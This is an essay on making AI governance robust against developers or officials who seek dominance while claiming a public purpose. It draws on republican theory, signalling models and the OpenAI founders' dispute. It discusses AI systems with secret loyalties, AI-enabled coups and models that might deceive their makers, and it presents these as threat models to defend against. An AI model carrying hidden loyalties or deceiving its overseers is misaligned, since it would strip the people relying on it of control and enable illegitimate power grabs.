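# Designing AI governance to withstand participants who seek dominance in the name of the public good

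## Who makes decisions about advanced AI, and where good faith is assumed

AI governance is deciding who may build and use artificial intelligence, on what conditions, and who can stop them. A governance architecture is the set of bodies, rules, powers and records through which people make, check and reverse decisions about an AI system. It includes company boards, safety policies, statutes, regulators, contracts and treaties. A participant is any person, company, body or state with a role in the architecture.

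Much of the current architecture of AI governance works only if participants roughly mean what they say. Companies write their own safety rules, report their own accidents and invite their own inspectors. That may be good enough when a participant wants the rules to succeed, but it is much less clear what happens when one acts in bad faith, taking part in a procedure while secretly intending to defeat its purpose. The stakes are highest if such a participant wants dominance, a capacity to interfere in other people's lives that those people can neither check nor undo. An architecture is robust if it still gives acceptable results when a stated number or kind of participants act in bad faith.

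### Frontier developers and their decisions

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models learn from very large amounts of text, code and other data, and can write, reason, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models do original work at the top of several fields. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood unproved for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Citing more than two dozen people familiar with the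 internal debates, Mills adds that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. Models also help build their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. However, Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the available data do not yet show AI automating white-collar jobs from end to end. Investors are still investing heavily. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

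Four decisions by AI developers matter most. The first is whether to train a stronger model, which commits a great deal of computing power and largely determines what the company will have available some months later. The developer then decides whether to use the finished model internally, whether to release it, either to everyone or to selected customers, and whether to supply it to a military, usually under a contract few outsiders can read.

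### The participants

Executives usually decide first and everyone else reacts. In the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials settle these matters in private meetings, with no political accountability. A company's board of directors can dismiss its executives or refuse a plan. At OpenAI and Anthropic, shareholders alone do not choose the board. Investors pay for the computing power and expect a return, so many of them have a reason to prefer speed. Employees see the most and see it earliest. Some of those who spoke to Mills fear that their executives will choose profit over safety, but employees have little formal power beyond complaining, leaving or telling someone outside the company.

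A company's legal form affects what its directors may do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and so is OpenAI's business arm. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Directors who give up some profit for the public good therefore have legal protection that directors of an ordinary company might lack. But they are not under much of an obligation to do so, because under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors decide how to strike this balance and members of the public generally cannot sue over their decisions.

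A developer's main internal rulebook is its safety framework, which sets out the dangers the developer looks for in its models, how much danger would call for stronger precautions, and what those precautions would be. Evidence about these dangers comes from frontier evaluations, which are structured tests of, for instance, whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives the people supervising it.

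Developers run many of these tests themselves, and outside evaluators run others. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are independent, such as METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities and reviews companies' own risk reports. Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given him the access he needed to do this.

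Regulators and states can compel developers, but they are not neutral. A single government may regulate a developer, buy from it and want it to beat foreign rivals. In September 2026, as Austin recounts, President Trump threatened the frontier companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. Later that month he hosted their leaders for the signing of a voluntary safety accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, was already investigating several of the signatories. The US government also had an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that the big companies had read it while open-source developers had largely been left out.

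### Why internal deployment is the hardest decision to see

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer, before release or without any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition that includes any model doing privileged work within the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The broader definition has some merit, since a model with access to the training pipeline can do damage that the same model in a public chat window cannot. Both definitions cover an unreleased model that a company uses for research.

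A developer can have good commercial reasons to reserve its best model for internal use. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour it employs, and a model that does their work speeds up development of the next model, which does that work even better. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leading company is best able to extend its lead. Releasing a model also requires work that doesn't advance the research, and Patel lists filters, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers and legal work. If both accounts are right, the gap between the models a company uses and those it sells will tend to grow. Stix and colleagues worry about a scenario in which power could build up undetected inside a company until it disrupts democratic institutions.

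Safety can also be a reason to hold a model back. Mills describes a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, because staff doubt that anyone can release them safely. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Patel goes further and argues that a model too untrustworthy for the public is certainly too untrustworthy to build its own successor. This argument seems strong if the worry is that the model will deceive its makers, but weaker if the worry is a malicious customer, because a company can at least choose and watch its own staff.

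Whatever a company's motives, outsiders see very little of how it uses its AI models internally. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company discloses. They also point out that regulators can't demand documents about a system unless they already know that it exists and that the law covers it, which are the facts the documents would show. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, the regulator keeps inspectors on site with access to real-time monitoring data.

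There may be no moment at which anyone decides to deploy a model internally. Unlike a public release, which has a date, an internal model can change gradually from an experiment to a daily tool as staff connect it to more systems, give it more permissions and retrain it on the company's own code. During that time it may run with fewer safeguards than a public model would. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request.

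Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the European Union's AI Act may cover models a company never releases. But detailed reports on a model's abilities and test results are due when the company places the model on the market. For purely internal systems, Kwon and Casper find that European regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures.

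### Where the rules depend on honesty

There is a reasonable case for relying on developers. They hold most of the technical knowledge, and a legislature that writes detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's frontier AI law on these grounds. Under that law, which has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies are supposed to check, but that part of the system is less developed. Kwon and Casper examined the California and New York laws in January 2026 and found no independent means of verification in either.

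The developer writes its own safety framework, including the test for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day through February. Each change is minor by the company's own criteria. By March the system may be substantially more capable, yet none of the changes will have required a new disclosure. The company eventually sends the state a periodic report, but the report only summarizes its risk assessment and leaves out the underlying data. An honest company would notice the cumulative change and report it, but a company that wanted to hide its progress could write criteria that never require a disclosure and still comply fully with its published framework.

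Incident reports have a similar weakness. Both states require developers to report serious safety incidents within a fixed time, but when an incident happens inside a company, the state will usually depend on the company to notice it, classify it correctly and report it. An employee might report it instead, but they would first have to recognise that the event mattered legally, and then accept some risk to their career, whatever protection the law offers.

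Outside evaluation is a partial remedy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that most of it so far has tested models through external interfaces before deployment, which reveals little about how a developer uses them internally. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "such as METR" ongoing access like that of an employee. Explaining why the company's own lengthy reports are not enough, he wrote, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). Embedded evaluators would narrow that choice considerably. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the developer still picks the evaluator, agrees the terms, and can decline to renew them.

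The White House accord of September 2026 extends the same approach to the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page text calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also building a joint standards body to coordinate testing and incident reporting. They are modeling it on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, which Austin argues works because a federal agency oversees it. The companies would fund the new body, but no federal agency would oversee it.

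This means an outsider reading the filings would have trouble telling if one of these companies were acting in bad faith, though it is not evidence that any of them is.

### A council of seven

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished training a model well ahead of anything its rivals have. If it uses the model for AI research inside the company, it could gain a permanent lead. By law, a seven-member council must approve this internal use before it begins. Two members always vote as the developer wishes, whether because they depend on it for money or because they sincerely agree with it. The developer tells the council that speed serves the public, since every month of delay postpones cures and gives a less careful rival time to catch up. The other five members are undecided.

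Frontier developers face no council of this kind today. The nearest thing is Anthropic's promise that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this commitment with some scorn. Anthropic decides which models qualify, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

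How well the council holds up against its two fixed votes depends largely on three parts of its design. The decision window is the time between notice of a decision and when it takes effect, during which others can examine it and object. Dissent is the objection itself, and depending on the rules, it may only be recorded or it may stop the decision. Auditability means that an independent party can establish, from complete and unaltered evidence, what the developer did and whether the rules allowed it.

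## Why a claim of public purpose does not show who seeks dominance

A public-purpose claim is a statement that an action or organisation serves the public, such as "for the benefit of humanity" or "national security". The developer in the hypothetical case made one when it told the council that speed would serve the public. It may have been sincere, but a company that wanted permanent power over everyone else would have said the same thing. Such claims are very easy to make, and nearly every company and government working on AI makes them.

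### Dominance as a capacity

The idea of dominance comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls it domination and bases his theory of political freedom on it. In *Republicanism* (1997) he describes it as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that someone else can make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to consider the interests and opinions of those affected. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he prefers "uncontrolled", meaning that the people subject to the power do not control how its holder uses it.

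Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave can live as he likes only while the master's goodwill lasts, so he has reason to flatter the master. By contrast, the state interferes with a citizen when it taxes her, but she shares control over how it does so if she can contest the tax law in court and vote to repeal it. Pettit worries about both private and public power, so the same test of whether people share control over the power they are subject to applies to a company, a ministry or an army.

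The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer objects that a power to interfere takes away little freedom if nobody is likely to use it. He imagines a gentle giant who could subdue the nearby villagers but prefers to be left alone. This seems right if the villagers know the giant well. The argument is less reassuring in AI governance, where outsiders would have to estimate the chance of interference largely from what those who hold the power tell them, and might have no way to correct a mistake.

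Many ambitious people don't seek dominance. A scientist who wants to be the first to cure a disease, and to be famous for it, can succeed without gaining power over other people's choices. A market leader doesn't dominate its customers in Pettit's sense if they can switch to a rival and a court can order the company to stop what it is doing. (Competition lawyers use "dominant" mainly to describe market power.) The company starts to dominate when customers lose those protections, for example because every rival is years behind and the regulator needs the company's models to do its own work. Persuasion isn't domination either, since people can examine the reasons on offer and say no. Deception is different because Pettit counts manipulation as interference.

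### Four actors with the same slogan

Suppose four chief executives each tell the council that their company builds AI for the benefit of humanity.

Anna is a sincere public servant and would hand over control if the public's representatives asked her to. She needs rules that let her do her work. But one day she will retire or lose a boardroom fight, and any unchecked power she has built up will pass to a successor whom nobody has assessed. Until then, everyone else depends on her goodwill, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kind master. A good design therefore can't exempt her from its checks.

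Ben is just as sincere, but he believes that someone will dominate and that his company would be better than a careless rival or a hostile state. He may disclose a great deal and keep most of his promises until a procedure threatens the lead he thinks humanity needs him to have. Screening for honesty won't catch him, so the design has to limit what he can obtain. Ben is hard to argue with because "better us than them" is sometimes true. The council might reasonably prefer him to the rival, but it would have no good reason to give him power that it couldn't take back.

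Carla was once like Anna, but her aims drifted under pressure from investors and competitors, and she may not have noticed. Anyone who assessed her at the start would have been right to clear her. To deal with cases like hers, the design needs recurring checks and powers that expire unless renewed.

David is lying. He will sign any statement of values and may falsify the records behind it, so the council needs evidence he doesn't control.

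Each of these four people gives the designer a reason to add a safeguard, but the council never has to tell them apart. It can set limits, repeat its checks and collect independent evidence for all of them. Motive matters more afterwards, when a court decides how severely to punish someone for a completed act.

### What a costless claim can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission*, in 1982. In their model, one party has information, another must make a decision that depends on it, and the two want somewhat different things. They showed that cheap talk can convey information when the parties' interests are close. As those interests diverge, the message becomes vaguer and eventually conveys nothing.

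Their main example can be adapted to the council. Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the number. The council wants to grant exactly as much freedom to use the model as its safety warrants, while the developer always wants 0.1 more. If the council took the developer's figure at face value, the developer would inflate it, so the council cannot rely on precise reports.

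A cruder report can still inform the council. The developer reports "low" if safety is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the council grants the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so it has no preference between them. Developers below 0.3 prefer the low grant and those above it prefer the high one, so none of them gains by lying. In general, the cutoff is 0.5 minus twice the gap between what the developer and the council want. At a gap of 0.25 the cutoff reaches zero, and the council can no longer learn anything from the report.

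Every developer wants the council to think it is acting in good faith, whether or not it is, so both kinds of developer have reason to claim a public purpose. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers seek dominance and that all 100 make the claim. After hearing it from one of them, the council should still put the chance that this developer seeks dominance at 20%. The same is true if only half of each group makes the claim, because the claim helps tell the groups apart only if one makes it more often than the other.

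The council can do better by asking each developer to sign an agreement to give up control of its model if an outside body finds against it. Suppose 64 of the 80 good-faith developers (80%) accept, and 4 of the 20 dominance-seekers (20%) do. Dominance-seekers then make up about 6% of the 68 developers that accept and 50% of the 32 that refuse. The economist Michael Spence used the example of educational qualifications in 1973 to explain why such a signal can work. It has to be harder to give for people who lack the quality it is supposed to show. Agreeing to give up control is hard for a dominance-seeker because it wants control.

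Even here, a refusal doesn't prove much about any particular developer, since half of those that refuse are honest. Their investors may not agree to the terms, or they may think the terms are bad.

The bigger difficulty is that dominance-seekers can learn to make commitments they may later escape. Suppose a dominance-seeker values the council's trust at 10 and would lose 15 by keeping the commitment, so it refuses to commit. But if it thinks it has an even chance of escaping later, through a loophole, a friendly court or a new government, its expected loss falls to 7.5 and it commits. With these numbers, any chance of escape above one in three is enough for it to commit. The following figures show what happens as more dominance-seekers reach this conclusion while the good-faith developers behave as before.

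| Dominance-seekers who accept (of 20) | Good-faith developers who accept (of 80) | Chance that a developer who accepts is a dominance-seeker | Chance that one who refuses is a dominance-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 64 | 14% | 38% |
| 16 | 64 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 64 | 24% | 0% |

Once 16 of the 20 dominance-seekers accept the commitment, acceptance is no better than the slogan at identifying them. If all 20 accept, the only developers who refuse are honest, and a council that still treats refusal as a warning sign will wrongly suspect them.

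AI may make this worse because a company that gains a decisive lead also gains money, political influence and perhaps technical means of evading its obligations. A promise that seemed hard to break when the company made it may then become easy to break. The council therefore needs commitments that will still bind the company after it becomes powerful, for example because somebody else already holds the keys, the money or the votes.

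### What OpenAI's founders feared about one another

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Much of their early correspondence became public through a lawsuit that Musk later brought, and it shows people who shared a public purpose trying to work out what the others really wanted. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails online. OpenAI (2024) published some of the most important ones in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while it was defending the case, and its selection favors its side.

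OpenAI's founders had to decide from the start who would interpret the public purpose. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that required, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied, "Agree on all". That December, Altman drafted an announcement saying that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Both men may have been sincere, since a committee of five may not feel like concentrated power to someone who trusts himself and his friends.

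OpenAI's founders were also less committed to openness than the name suggested. In January 2016 Sutskever told the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup". Two months later Brockman proposed a milder version for a magazine's fact-checker, so the founders didn't keep the idea entirely private. Still, an outsider who took the name literally would have misjudged their plans.

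By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. In September, Musk proposed a structure in which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Investors in the first round, which would be mostly his own money, would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He expected the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members as new investors and independent directors joined. On a 16-member board, he wrote, he would have 25% influence, and if everyone else was truly against the founders, "we should probably lose".

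The same email, however, required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one, so any two directors on a board of seven could block an addition. This rule gave the other founders a veto too, and Musk may have meant it to protect everyone. But his four appointees could have blocked the growth that was supposed to dilute his control.

A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent an email headed "Honest Thoughts". Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as people across the board). They replied that his conduct in the negotiation had shown how important absolute control was to him. They feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary", a worry more about his intentions changing than about him lying. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create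 an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, but told Musk it was also a bad idea to create a structure where "you could become a dictator if ...". Musk had said their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they thought this would matter much less once the company was on track to build AGI.

Brockman and Sutskever were also suspicious of Altman. They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that hopes of a financial return had affected their own decisions and that they hadn't spoken their "full truth". Nine minutes later, Musk replied that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment to remain a nonprofit. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman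 and Sutskever, according to a summary by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

"Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", Brockman wrote to Musk about OpenAI in January 2018, adding that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit to keep it. The remark isn't cynical in context, as he also wanted more work on safety and argued against a reckless race. But it shows why a council can't learn much about leaders' intentions from a company's noble mission, which helps the company recruit staff and win political trust whatever those intentions are.

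### What the trial settled

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a charitable mission and enriching themselves. In court, each side explained the 2017 negotiations in its own favour.

Musk cited his role as the main funder, testifying that "initial control would make sense" in a for-profit company if nearly all the money came from him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*. New investors would then have reduced his share. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he thought his co-founders really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible.

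Altman told the jury that Musk had promised to hold control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). This is the closest thing in the case to someone who seeks dominance refusing a commitment that would limit him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026) reports that Brockman also testified that Musk had rejected proposals to limit his authority. But both witnesses were defendants, and even if they were right, an investor might refuse such terms simply because he was supplying most of the money. Altman's credibility was also in dispute. Former directors testified that they had removed him in November 2023 over concerns about his honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight, although he returned within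 days.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously against Musk after less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue for breach of charitable trust. He had argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested in 2023, while OpenAI pointed out that its for-profit arm dated from 2019. The jury concluded that he had known about the conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed, as Swift and Miller (2026) report in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*.

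The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. They also didn't rule on OpenAI's defence, described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that Musk had "unclean hands" because he tried to hire away staff for a rival AI business. After the verdict, Musk said he would appeal.

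The court record leaves motive open on both sides. The emails show that Musk proposed to control the company at first, that two of his co-founders told him this could lead to a dictatorship, and that money influenced those co-founders. They don't show whether Musk would have let his control lapse, or whether Altman opposed him out of principle, rivalry or both. Musk's lawyers also confronted Brockman with a private journal entry in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry suggests that he had doubts about the plan, but it doesn't show what he finally intended. A future regulator is unlikely to have more evidence than this, and will have to decide before a trial rather than eight years after the events.

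The case also shows how claiming a public purpose might have consequences for an organisation, if a court can hold it to its charitable mission. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's $38 million in donations came without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. The jury didn't decide that point, and Musk lost because he had missed the time limit. A mission statement therefore constrains an organisation only as far as someone is able to enforce it in time.

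### How institutions could lose control of power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. According to the research organisation Forethought's own summary, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to try are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies would not be immune. All of these people can already claim to serve a public purpose.

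Taking power has always required many people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did this work and answered only to the head of the institution, that check would disappear without any change in the law. Even a properly elected head of state could then give an improper order that no one was in a position to refuse.

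AI systems might also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while really serving someone else, perhaps a person at the company that built them. An army or ministry could then buy a system in good faith without knowing who could ultimately direct it.

The third risk is exclusive access. A few officials in a company or government might be the only people able to use systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons development and cyber operations. This could happen because their project was far ahead of all others, or because a small group within the project controlled access to its systems.

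Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, increase oversight of frontier projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

This forecast depends on AI systems surpassing top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. The first safeguard also has a weakness, because it relies on the leaders of AI projects to enforce rules that they are among the most likely to break. Sharing access and using several providers still help when one leader is untrustworthy, though sharing adds risk because each additional user might misuse the system. But none of these measures requires anyone to find out beforehand which official secretly wants power.

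### Rules about position

American federal judges may not hear a case involving a company in which they own even one share. Nobody has to prove that the judge is biased, and an honest judge has to step aside too. Rules for AI can work the same way, depending on a developer's position and capacity: whether it is far ahead of its rivals, how many people can instruct its strongest model, and whether anyone outside can stop or reverse what it does.

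Some proposals already take this approach. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies base each person's access to powerful internal models on what their work requires, and that a dedicated board oversee internal deployment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the approach only in part. It warns of a takeover by "whoever controls superintelligence" and recommends distributing data centres and access to frontier AI among many parties. But it also recommends making it more likely that the most powerful actors are "responsible, competent, and accountable". An institution can make someone accountable by giving others the power to remove or overrule them. Whether someone is responsible depends on their character, which OpenAI's founders couldn't judge in one another after two years of working together.

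Both sides of the 2017 dispute had used the argument from position. Sutskever and Brockman objected to what Musk could do if he chose. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders hadn't wanted AGI under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). Applied consistently, that principle also covers Altman and any president or general who gains the same power.

Judging developers by their motives would also give officials dangerous discretion. They could call a critic power-hungry and a friend public-spirited, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. It is easier to contest a finding that a company's model exceeds a published threshold, or that only three people can give the model instructions.

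These requirements burden honest actors. In the example of 100 developers, 80 have done nothing wrong but would still have to wait, answer questions and give up some control. Delay can hurt patients waiting for a treatment, and paperwork usually hurts small companies more than large ones. The council could try to spare honest developers by exempting everyone who accepts the costly commitment. Even on the most favourable figures, that would exempt 4 of the 20 dominance-seekers and give the other 16 a strong reason to accept as well.

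Making the burden depend on capacity is a better way to reduce it, so that a small laboratory with an ordinary model faces very little and a company close to an irreversible lead faces a great deal. The honest leader still has a serious complaint, because if she obeys the rules and a rival outside their reach does not, the lead may pass to exactly the kind of person the rules were meant to stop. Her complaint is strongest when the rival is a foreign state, and it would be just as serious if the council were certain of her good intentions.

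## Whether to design for the worst participant

The honest leader's complaint that she is burdened by rules written to guard against someone worse is much older than AI. Political writers have long disagreed about whether a constitution should suit the people who will probably run it or withstand the worst people who might.

### Hume and Madison

Hume's 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* makes the best-known case for planning around the worst participant. In designing a government, he wrote, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except his private interest. The designer should arrange offices and powers so that even a knave serves the public by pursuing that interest. Otherwise people have to rely on their rulers' goodwill, which Hume considered no security at all, and are in the same position as Pettit's slave with a kind master.

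Hume found it strange that the maxim of presuming everyone a knave should be true in politics but "false in fact", and he gave two explanations. First, people behave worse in groups, because a party member knows his own side will approve of whatever helps it and soon learns to ignore everyone else. Second, a senate decides by majority, so if self-interest sways even a bare majority, the whole senate acts as if it had no public-spirited members. On the seven-member council, four self-interested members could outvote three honest ones.

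Hume's main example doesn't fit his maxim well. The House of Commons controlled the government's money and could, he thought, have taken the crown's powers one by one. It held back because the crown had many offices to give away, and the members this won over, together with the honest ones, were enough to protect it. Hume's opponents called this corruption, and he didn't object much to the name. A reformer who set out to remove every knavish influence might have removed the check that kept the Commons from taking the crown's powers. Hume also noted how hard it is to decide how much power to give a single person, because an amount that is safe with one king may be too much for a more ambitious successor. The same problem arises with a chief executive who has sole control of a frontier model.

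Alexander Hamilton borrowed the maxim from Hume, and the American founders gave it a more practical form. *The Federalist 51* (1788), which historians usually credit to James Madison, argued that voters are the main control on a government but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". Madison wanted each office-holder to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also wanted members of each branch to have as little say as possible over who sits in the others and what they earn. He hoped that a large country would contain so many competing interests that an unjust majority could rarely form.

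Madison's method of setting ambition against ambition can work even if the participants who watch each other aren't virtuous, as long as each would lose something if another won. AI governance has plenty of such participants, because every frontier developer would suffer from a rival's permanent lead. But a rival would also oppose an honest leader's harmless plan, and would probably like the lead for itself. The method also fails when ambitions coincide, for example when a government wants a model as much as its developer does.

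### The argument, step by step

Applied to AI, the case for designing around the worst participant runs as follows:

1. Other people cannot reliably see a participant's motives.
2. Positions of power attract people who want power.
3. One undetected dominance-seeker could do great harm that would be hard to reverse.
4. The rules should therefore hold even against a dominance-seeker.

The quarrel among OpenAI's founders supports the first premise, but that premise covers only motives. Interests are easier to see because a council member's employer, shareholdings and appointer are on record. Hume himself recommended looking at the separate interest of each body.

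Evidence for the second premise is mixed. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had students in Bangalore roll a die in private and paid them more for higher reported numbers. Students who reported implausibly high totals were more likely to want government jobs. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, by Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019), reports a similar test in Denmark, where the more honest students preferred public service. Both studies measured cheating for small sums, which is different from wanting dominance. The argument doesn't need this premise, however. If one candidate in twenty is a dominance-seeker and the council's seven members are drawn at random, there is still a 30% chance that the council includes at least one.

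The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is false for most decisions. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) opposes designing for knaves but fairly reports the main defence of it, which is that harm grows disproportionately as behaviour gets worse, so average behaviour is a poor guide. Suppose a strict rule imposes 1 unit of harm on everyone through delay and paperwork, and there is a 5% chance that the participant is acting in bad faith. If bad faith would do 10 units of harm, the expected loss without the rule is 0.5 and the rule isn't worth having. If it would do 100 units, the expected loss is 5 and the rule is well worth having, provided it works. A late incident report would probably do little harm, while exclusive use of a model that could produce a permanent lead would do a lot, if such a lead is possible, which nobody has yet shown.

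The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule would resist the conclusion even if he granted all three premises. In *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), he criticises what he calls precautionary constitutionalism, the habit of writing rules mainly to prevent the worst abuses. Precautions may fail to stop an abuse, sacrifice something else of value, or even cause the abuse they were meant to prevent. For example, a government too weak to become a dictatorship may handle an emergency so badly that people welcome a dictator. Correcting an abuse after it happens can also be better than trying to prevent it. Vermeule wants designers to weigh all the risks together, including those that precautions create, instead of giving one of them priority.

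He seems right that precaution can't be the only aim. A council that can stop a developer might let a worse rival abroad take the lead, and the council itself is worth capturing. But an abuse can be corrected afterwards only if someone still has the power to correct it. His criticism is therefore a strong objection to strict rules for ordinary matters, but a much weaker one to strict rules for the few decisions that could leave no one able to correct a participant.

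### How many bad-faith members a council can tolerate

Members acting in bad faith can make a council fail in two ways, by approving something on their own or by blocking something that all the honest members want. Let *n* be the number of members, *f* the number in bad faith and *q* the number of votes needed to approve.

Suppose *f* of *n* members act in bad faith and approval requires *q* votes. The bad-faith members cannot approve a plan alone if *q* > *f*, and they cannot block one if the honest members have enough votes without them, which means *q* ≤ *n* − *f*. With seven members, two of them acting in bad faith, a requirement of three, four or five votes meets both conditions. But if only three votes are required, two separate groups of three could approve contradictory plans. Four is the smallest majority, so any two approving groups share at least one member. Four votes are enough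 if everyone sees the same evidence and votes on the same text.

Requiring four of seven members to approve a decision isn't enough if captured members can tell different people different things. Suppose members A to E are honest, F and G are captured, and members sign approvals separately, without meeting. F and G tell A and B that the developer will use the model for one month under supervision, and all four sign that version. F and G then show C and D more reassuring test results, and those four sign a version with no time limit. Each version has four genuine signatures, no honest member has signed twice, and the developer can act on whichever version it prefers.

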